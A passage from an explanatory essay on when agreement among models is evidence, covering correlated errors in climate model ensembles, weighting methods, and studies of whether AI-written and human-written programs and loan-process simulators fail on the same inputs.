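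The figures of 7.5 and 9 also exclude the average error, which matters most to somebody who averages the results, because Pennell and Reichler had already removed it. With that error included, the eigenvalue method gave only three to four effective models. Even this overstates how much averaging helps, because the eigenvalue method measures how many different patterns of error there are, not how far the errors cancel. When all pairs have the same correlation ρ, the eigenvalue formula simplifies to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ²). For 24 models and a correlation of 0.5, it gives 3.6, while the formula for averages, which does measure how far the errors cancel, gives 1.9.

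The effective number also depends on what the researchers compare. It ranged from three to 15, and was higher for patchy quantities such as rainfall than for smooth, large-scale ones such as temperature high in the atmosphere. A set of loan simulators could likewise differ in their estimates of staff workload but give nearly identical estimates of waiting times.

### Does agreement confirm a result?

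The biologist Richard Levins made the classic case for agreement in 1966, when he wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". He recommended studying a problem with several models that share a biological assumption but make different simplifications. If they all lead to the same result, the result probably doesn't depend on the simplifications.

Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that models may agree because of something they have in common, even if it is false. Agreement guarantees that a result is true only if at least one of the models is known to be true.

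Both positions are partly right about the simulators with the one-day constant. If those simulators store the queue differently and process events in different orders but still agree on Sarah's closing date, those differences probably don't affect it. That narrows down where a mistake could be, but the agreement doesn't test the constant, because every program uses it. The manager needs separate evidence for whatever the programs share. Climate scientists have some for their models, because the core of those models comes from well-established physics.

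In *When Climate Models Agree* (2011), the philosopher Wendy Parker examined what else would have to be true for agreement to count as evidence. Agreement would count if the models covered the plausible possibilities so thoroughly that at least one was probably adequate for the question. But collections of climate models contain whatever research centres contribute, and nobody selects them to cover the full range. A good record on similar questions could also help, though no record exists for the climate of the late 21st century. Parker called her findings disappointing because none of the arguments she considered justified a significant increase in confidence. Her caution is right when all the models share a false assumption, because they may then all be inadequate.

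Dethier, in *Contrast Classes and Agreement in Climate Modeling*, considers this too strict for yes-or-no questions. Agreement is evidence if it is more likely when the answer is right than when it is wrong, even if the models aren't independent. Dethier's example is ten poor models, each only 1.5 times as likely to support a hypothesis if it is true as if it is false. If they were independent, their agreement would favour the hypothesis by a factor of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. Dethier then supposes that the models' similarity reduces this factor to a fifth, or about 12, which should still raise someone's confidence from 50% to 92%.

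The factor of five is invented, and a possible shared fault can make it much larger. Let s be the probability that all the simulators share a fault that makes them answer "yes" to a question regardless of the truth. Even if the right answer is "no", they will all answer "yes" with a probability of at least s. If the right answer is "yes", the probability that they all say so is at most 1. Therefore

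P(all answer yes | yes is right) / P(all answer yes | no is right) ≤ 1/s.

If s is 10%, agreement can multiply the odds that the answer is right by ten at most. A manager who began at 50% confidence can't justify going above 91%, however many simulators agree. If s is 50%, the limit is 67%. The value of agreement therefore depends on how likely a shared fault is, which the manager has to judge from other evidence.

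Dethier defends climate models by arguing that scientists test them thoroughly and would probably have found any fault bad enough to make the models worse than a coin toss. Dethier also cites evidence that when climate models make wrong predictions, they tend to be wrong in different ways. These are good reasons to take the models' agreement seriously, but they are much weaker for the six loan simulators that all ignored the new odds, because those simulators had passed their history check and gave identical wrong answers.

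### Agreement on many questions

Parker (2024), in *Climate Science*, describes another way agreement can be informative. Models that are right only slightly more than half the time will often split on a yes-or-no question. So if models nearly all agree on question after question, they are probably either almost always right or almost always wrong. Scientists with good reason to rule out "almost always wrong" can then conclude that the shared answers are very likely right. The argument assumes that most of the models are about equally reliable and that there are effectively at least half a dozen of them.

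Suppose the manager starts with a 50% chance that the simulators are almost always right about a type of question, a 45% chance that they are mediocre, and a 5% chance that they are almost always wrong. Complete agreement on many such questions practically rules out the mediocre option and raises the other two to 91% and 9%. Their ratio stays at ten to one because the simulators are equally likely to all agree in either case. The manager can reasonably trust the simulators more, but a shared error that makes them almost always wrong is also more likely than before. For questions about odds that never varied in the records, a starting estimate of 5% would have been too low.

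Parker also points out that a small shared bias can make most models wrong when the truth is close to a threshold. Suppose a third appraiser would bring the average wait down to 4.9 days, and the manager asks whether it would be below five. If every simulator overestimates the wait by 0.2 days, they will all estimate 5.1 days and give the manager the wrong answer, although their estimates are nearly right.

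If the manager asks for a range instead, agreement can't show which range is better. Dethier considers this the real weakness of agreement. If ten simulators' estimates of the wait all fall between four and six days, they also all fall between two and eight. The manager has to look at how the ten estimates are distributed, and shared errors make that distribution too narrow.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, makes a rough allowance for this. According to Parker, it usually fits a normal curve to the models' results and takes the range that contains the middle 90%. It then gives the true value at least a 66% chance of falling in that range, rather than 90%. This gave a likely warming of 1.4 to 3.1°C by the end of the century under one moderate scenario. The size of the reduction is a judgement, and Parker notes that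 one could ask why it isn't larger.

### Giving related simulators less weight

Researchers can reduce the influence of models that resemble each other instead of discounting the whole result. Kuma and colleagues did this in two ways. Family weighting divides a family's weight equally among its members. Ancestry weighting splits that weight equally at each branch of the family tree. If one model gave rise to B and C, and C gave rise to D and E, then B gets half the weight and D and E get a quarter each. The two methods produced very similar results.

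Other methods use the models' output, which doesn't require a family tree. Sanderson, Knutti and Caldwell (2015), in *A Representative Democracy to Reduce Interdependency in a Multi-Model Ensemble*, belong to this line of work. A common form of the weight for model i is proportional to

1 / (1 + Σ exp(−(dᵢⱼ/D)²)),

where the sum covers all the other models j, dᵢⱼ is the difference between the outputs of i and j, and D sets how close two outputs must be to count as similar. A model unlike any other gets a weight of nearly 1. Two identical models get half each, so together they count as one.

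But outputs can also be similar because they are right. Suppose three separately written simulators correctly estimate a wait of 8 days and a faulty fourth one estimates 20. The simple mean is 11 days. The formula gives each correct simulator a third of the faulty one's weight, which raises the mean to 14.

Researchers can avoid this by comparing errors instead of outputs, as Pennell and Reichler did, but this requires observations. Weights based on ancestry also avoid it, because they don't depend on the outputs. However, they reduce the influence of every model in a large family, even when those models produce very different results.

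Researchers can also select models instead of weighting them. The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium chose an initial set of 16 models that covers ten of the 14 families. Merrifield and colleagues (2023) combine three criteria in *Climate model Selection by Independence, Performance, and Spread*. Selecting models by past performance may help less than expected. Reifen and Toumi (2009), in *Climate projections*, found no evidence that any subset of models predicted significantly better than the full set.

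None of these methods can correct an error that every model shares. If ten estimates are all two days too long, any weighted average of them is two days too long as well.

### What is different about AI-written simulators

The arithmetic of shared errors applies to both climate models and loan simulators, but the numbers it needs are harder to estimate for loan simulators. Climate scientists know much about which earlier models theirs were built from, while most AI companies don't disclose what they trained their language models on.

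Loan records also provide fewer errors to compare than decades of climate observations do. Climate models are at least slightly wrong almost everywhere, but loan simulators that pass a history check may have no errors on the records, which leaves nothing to correlate. To measure a correlation, the office would need what-if questions with known answers, and the result for one process may not apply to another.

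In other respects the loan office has an advantage over climate modelers. It has written rules and staff who know how they work in practice, while no document gives the exact rules for how clouds form. Its simulators are also far smaller than a climate model. When several of them agree on an important answer, someone can list the constants and rules they share and check each one against the written rules or with the staff.

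## Can simulators be generated so that they err differently?

The fewer mistakes a set of simulators shares, the less the staff have to check by hand. An office could therefore try to get simulators that make different mistakes, for example by ordering one in Python and one in Java, or one from a language model and one from a programmer. Engineers call this forced diversity. Under Littlewood and Miller's covariance formula, it could work very well, but we can't tell from the formula which differences make simulators fail in different cases.

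Almeida and colleagues ran the broadest test so far, on three old programming-contest problems. The first, 3n+1, involves chains of numbers. From any starting number, each even number is halved and each odd number is tripled and increased by one, until the chain reaches 1. Given two numbers i and j, the program must find the longest chain that starts between them. In Factovisors, the program must determine whether one number divides the factorial of another. In Factors and Factorials, it must find the prime factors of a factorial.

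Fourteen models wrote 24,800 programs per problem in C, C++, Java and Pascal, most of them at five settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. The researchers compared these with archived contest entries that people wrote before language models were in common use. After discarding entries that failed every test and keeping one per author in each language, they had 15,295 human programs for 3n+1, 935 for Factovisors and 2,840 for Factors and Factorials.

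### A ratio for pairs

The researchers counted a pair of programs as failing only if both failed on the same input, and calculated

R = failure rate of a single program / failure rate of a pair.

This suits an alarm, because comparing two programs can miss an error only if both are wrong. When the two programs fail equally often, 1/R is the chance that the second fails when the first has failed, which is the largest share of errors the alarm could miss. In the earlier example with easy and hard questions, R is 0.05/0.0169, or about 3, so the alarm could miss up to about a third of errors.

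If failures were independent, R would be 1 divided by the failure rate. More reliable programs therefore tend to have higher ratios, and a fair comparison needs programs that fail equally often. To get this, Almeida and colleagues discarded the worst programs step by step until the average failure rate reached a chosen level. These are their results for Factovisors when the average program fails once in 100,000 runs:

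| Pair | Ratio | Largest share of errors an alarm could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Human and model | 407 | 0.25% |
| Two humans | 212 | 0.47% |
| Two models | 119 | 0.84% |
| If failures were independent | 100,000 | 0.001% |

On 3n+1, some groups of human–model pairs did better than they would have if their errors were independent. Pairs drawn at random from a pool of human and model programs did much worse than human–model pairs, because many of the random pairs consist of two human programs.

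Changing the programming language also helped in many cases. On 3n+1, with programs that failed once in 20,000 runs, pairing a model-written C++ program with a model-written Java program gave a ratio of 44,378, compared with 4,790 for pairs drawn from all the model-written programs. Among the human programs, pairing similar languages such as C and C++ helped little. On Factovisors, people gained more than the models, with human C++ and Java pairs reaching 817 at a level where model pairs reached 349. Using a less common language can also leave fewer usable programs, as about two-thirds of the models' Pascal programs for 3n+1 were useless.

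Raising the temperature increased the ratio for pairs of model-written programs to 3.5 on 3n+1 and 4.7 on Factovisors, but it stayed near 1.15 on the third problem. Higher temperatures also produced fewer valid programs. For Factovisors, the number fell from 3,723 at the lowest setting to 1,964 at the highest. Temperature made no difference for human–model pairs.

### What the largest ratios measure

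Some of these ratios reflect the size of the pool more than its diversity. If filtering leaves 896 perfect programs and one faulty one, a random pair fails only when both draws pick the faulty program, so the ratio is exactly 897. The human C programs for Factors and Factorials included 896 perfect ones, and their published ratio at the strictest level was 897. The models' C programs included 383 perfect ones, and their ratio was 384. Almeida and colleagues present this as people achieving more than double the models' improvement, but it shows only that the archive held more perfect programs than the models' pool did.

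Draws that pick one program twice also lower the figure of 212 for human pairs on Factovisors, where only 547 human programs were perfect. Leaving those draws out raises the figure to roughly 340. The figure for model pairs hardly changes, because that pool had nearly 6,000 programs. A human–model pair is then only a little better than two human programs (407 against 340), and the gap could easily be due to chance, since the remaining human programs had fewer than 30 failures in total. But a human–model pair is still more than three times as good as two model-written programs, which is the comparison that matters to an office that has one AI-written simulator and wants a second.

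The filtering also removes the most important shared mistake. On 3n+1, more than a fifth of the human programs failed on each of 3,725 of the 5,000 test inputs, and so did more than a fifth of the programs by the open models, which anyone can download and run. Almeida and colleagues don't name the cause, but the number of inputs suggests that the failing programs simply count up from i to j, which does nothing when i is larger than j. The tests combine every i from 1 to 100 with every j from 1 to 50, and i is larger than j in exactly 3,725 of those combinations.

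Such programs fail about three-quarters of the tests, so the filtering discards them early, and almost none can be left by the time the ratios reach the thousands. The researchers could filter this way because they had the right answers. The loan office can screen its simulators only on past applications, where the one-day constant does no harm.

The reversed inputs probably also explain why temperature made no difference to human–model pairs. Their ratio on 3n+1 was always about 2.34, which would mean that when the model's program fails, the human one fails 43% of the time. That is about how often human programs failed on the reversed inputs. As long as the model's programs fail only on those inputs, the randomness of its output doesn't affect the ratio.

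The most extreme ratio, over 2.9 million, came from pairing human programs with open models' programs on 3n+1. If the programs had failed independently, the ratio would have been 100,000. But with roughly 8,000 human programs, 6,000 model programs and 5,000 inputs, a single shared failure would produce a ratio of about 2.9 million, and a second would halve it.

Almeida and colleagues distrust this figure as well, for a different reason that they call an improvement paradox. A weak partner can raise the ratio without adding much. Suppose program A fails on 0.1% of questions and program B on 49.9%, independently. Their average failure rate is 25%, and both fail on about 0.05%, so the ratio is about 500. But A alone fails on only 0.1%, and an alarm that compared the two could miss half of A's errors while going off on half of all questions. The researchers matched the failure rates of the two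 pools, so this probably isn't the main reason for the 2.9 million, but it is a good reason never to average a strong program's failure rate with a weak one's.

### Why language helped here but not elsewhere

Ron et al. and Nogueira et al. found much less benefit from changing the language, partly because of how benefit is measured. A rise from 4,790 to 44,378 only lowers the share of errors an alarm could miss from 0.02% to 0.002%, and either would be excellent.

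The rest probably comes from the kind of fault that remained. Once the filtering had removed programs that misunderstood the task, many of the remaining faults may have been slips that depend on the language. In C, for example, a calculation can exceed the largest number a variable can hold and continue with a wrong value without warning, while Python's whole numbers grow as needed. The programs from Ron and colleagues' agents still contained a misunderstanding, the confusion of the two circles, which appeared in Pascal, Python and Rust.

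Writing the loan office simulator in a second programming language might expose an overflow or a rounding fault. It would do little about Sarah's form, because a model can write code in any language that assumes every form takes a day.

### Prescribing the method

The office could instead tell each generator how to build its simulator. One simulator could jump from event to event, and might mishandle a task that runs past closing time. Another could advance the clock a minute at a time, checking which staff are free at each step, and might mishandle two files that arrive in the same minute.

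Without such instructions, models tend to choose similar methods. *DivAlgo* (Jangra and Muresan, 2026) tested 24 models by having each write 50 programs per problem for 1,000 contest problems. It estimated the number of different algorithms in each set with a score that ranges from 1, if all the programs work alike, to the number of programs, if they all work differently. Human solutions scored 14.3 on average, while the most varied model scored 4.8, even though it had nearly twice as many solutions. Prompting for variety, such as asking a model for a solution unlike its previous ones, reached about 70% of the human level at best. Pooling all 24 models' programs written without such prompts gave less variety than prompting one model well.

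Small details of a prompt can change the choice of algorithm too. In *The Invisible Lottery* (2026), Jangra and Muresan report that even a team name or a colour theme could shift it. Naming the algorithm outright was the most reliable way to control the choice. An office can do that easily, and it is probably better than asking for something "creative", which made almost no difference to shared failures in Nogueira and colleagues' tests.

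But different algorithms have not been shown to fail on different inputs. The human solutions in Jangra and Muresan's collection were all correct, so the score describes how programs work and does not measure where they fail. In the programs written by Knight and Leveson's students, unrelated faults often caused failures on the same inputs.

Simulators can differ in notation as well as algorithm. *AlgoPilot* (2026) has models solve the same problems in five forms: ordinary code, reasoning in text, a planning language, logical constraints and an optimization model. Some of the failures it lists are answers in the wrong form, so an office that orders a program and a set of constraints should check that it hasn't received two programs. The best evidence that form matters for simulators comes from the loan study, where the same two Claude models made far fewer errors on the platform whose input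 format listed probabilities. However, the explicit list could explain that difference, rather than the notation.

### Code that only looks different

*PatchyBFT* (2026) uses several language models to vary the code of fault-tolerant systems, in the hope that the versions won't all contain the same bug. It accepts a new version if the code is not a clone of an earlier one and the compiled program differs. Neither condition shows that the versions fail on different inputs. Nogueira and colleagues found that programs with quite different code often failed on the same tests.

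An older tool, *Galápagos* (Ron, Gaspar and colleagues, 2024), deliberately preserved the original code's behaviour. It had language models rewrite C functions in C or Go, and kept a rewrite only if a formal checker proved that it always behaves like the original. From 30 functions, it obtained 234 such variants, 126 of which still differed after compilation.

Their purpose was to protect against faults in the compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions. In one example, a compiler bug makes a correct program print −1 instead of −3. Such bugs often depend on how the code is written, so a rewritten function may avoid them. But a mistake in the original function carries over to every variant. Similarly, if the office had a model translate its faulty loan simulator into Java, Sarah's form would still take a day even if the translation were perfect.

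### An answer without a second simulator

A bigger change is to get the second answer without writing a program. Abdul-Muumin and colleagues did this by comparing simulators with Claude Haiku's reading of the document. On OTF-Tools, the platform with the most errors, the comparison missed only 29 of the 243 wrong answers from the Claude models' simulators (about 12%), because Haiku gave the same answers. By comparison, when one OTF-Tools simulator was wrong, a second one for the same process was also wrong at least 40% of the time, although not always with the same answer.

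Haiku had also written some of those simulators, so changing the method apparently helped even without a change of author.

Comparing the simulators with the reader caused many answers to be rejected. On OTF-Tools, the share of questions with a released answer fell from 87% to 60%. The coding agent's simulators had no errors to catch, yet the comparison lowered their share from 98% to 75%. The method was more useful with the open models' simulators, most of which could not reproduce the records. A history check released answers to 4.9% of the questions, while requiring agreement with the reader released answers to 15.5%. In both cases, 18 of the released answers were wrong.

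### Two documents instead of one

The reader and the simulators still depended on the same document. To vary the document too, two employees could interview the staff separately and each write down the rules, and each version could go to a different generator. One employee might write that the form takes a day, and the other that the applicant fills in the form and the system records how long it took. The resulting simulators would then give different results for Sarah.

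There is little direct evidence on how well this works. Abdul-Muumin and colleagues reworded 24 sentences of the rules, and four separate AI agents reproduced every recorded run from the new text. But the team tested simulators built from the original wording, so the experiment doesn't show whether different wording leads to different faults.

Rewording may help with a sentence that models tend to misread, but a language model that rewords the first document will probably carry over any wrong rule in it. The second document adds most if its author goes back to the staff. Some disagreements between simulators will then come from the documents and not the code, but those are also worth knowing about.

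### Choosing generators by their record

The office could measure how often different models' programs fail together, rather than guess which models differ. In Nogueira and colleagues' tests, the ranking of model pairs by overlap in failures closely matched their ranking by gain from voting. The choice of languages mattered much less than the choice of models. With three-program votes, every pair of languages achieved between 0.41 and 0.45 of the gain that independent failures would give, while the best pair of models achieved 0.59.

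That 0.59 is probably a somewhat optimistic forecast. Twelve models form 66 pairs, and the researchers measured overlap and gain on the same problems, so part of the top pair's lead may be luck. An office should choose a pair on one set of questions and confirm the choice on another.

It would also need many questions with known answers. Suppose model A's simulators are wrong on 5% of questions, and that one possible partner shares a third of those errors while a second shares 2% of them. With 100 questions, A makes about five errors. The first partner would share one or two of them and the second probably none, which is too small a difference to rely on. With 1,000 questions, A makes about 50 errors, of which the first partner would share about 17 and the second about one. The released questions from the loan study could be a start, but the result might not carry over to a different process.

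### Mistakes in the shared material

Simulators written by different programmers, in different languages and with different algorithms, can still share an error if they are all based on the same wrong instruction. If the loan office's document gives the wrong closing hour, better generators will produce simulators that match the document more closely and agree more often, which makes the error harder to notice. In a message to the system safety mailing list in June 2026, Derek Jones pointed to a paper with five implementations, each in a different language, of one 23,000-line specification. He concluded that the question of correctness had moved from the code to the specification.

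Even a perfect comparison would miss an error that all the designs share. *NoTB* (2026) describes a method in which a formal tool proves that hardware designs by different families of language models behave identically for every possible sequence of inputs. Requiring more families to agree means accepting fewer designs, with more confidence in each. The proof rules out differences on untested inputs, but two designs that correctly implemented the same wrong rule would also pass.

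An omission in a specification can do as much damage as a wrong rule. If nothing in the 3n+1 problem statement indicated that i could be larger than j, adding a sentence saying so would probably have prevented more shared failures than any change of programming language.

Errors in shared data can affect every version too. Suppose the loan system records the time spent on a form in whole days, rounded up. An applicant who finished in an hour would be recorded as taking a day, and any simulator fitted to those records would use the wrong duration. A history check would not reveal the error, because it uses the same records. To find it, somebody would have to compare the records with another source, such as the times when applicants opened and submitted the form.
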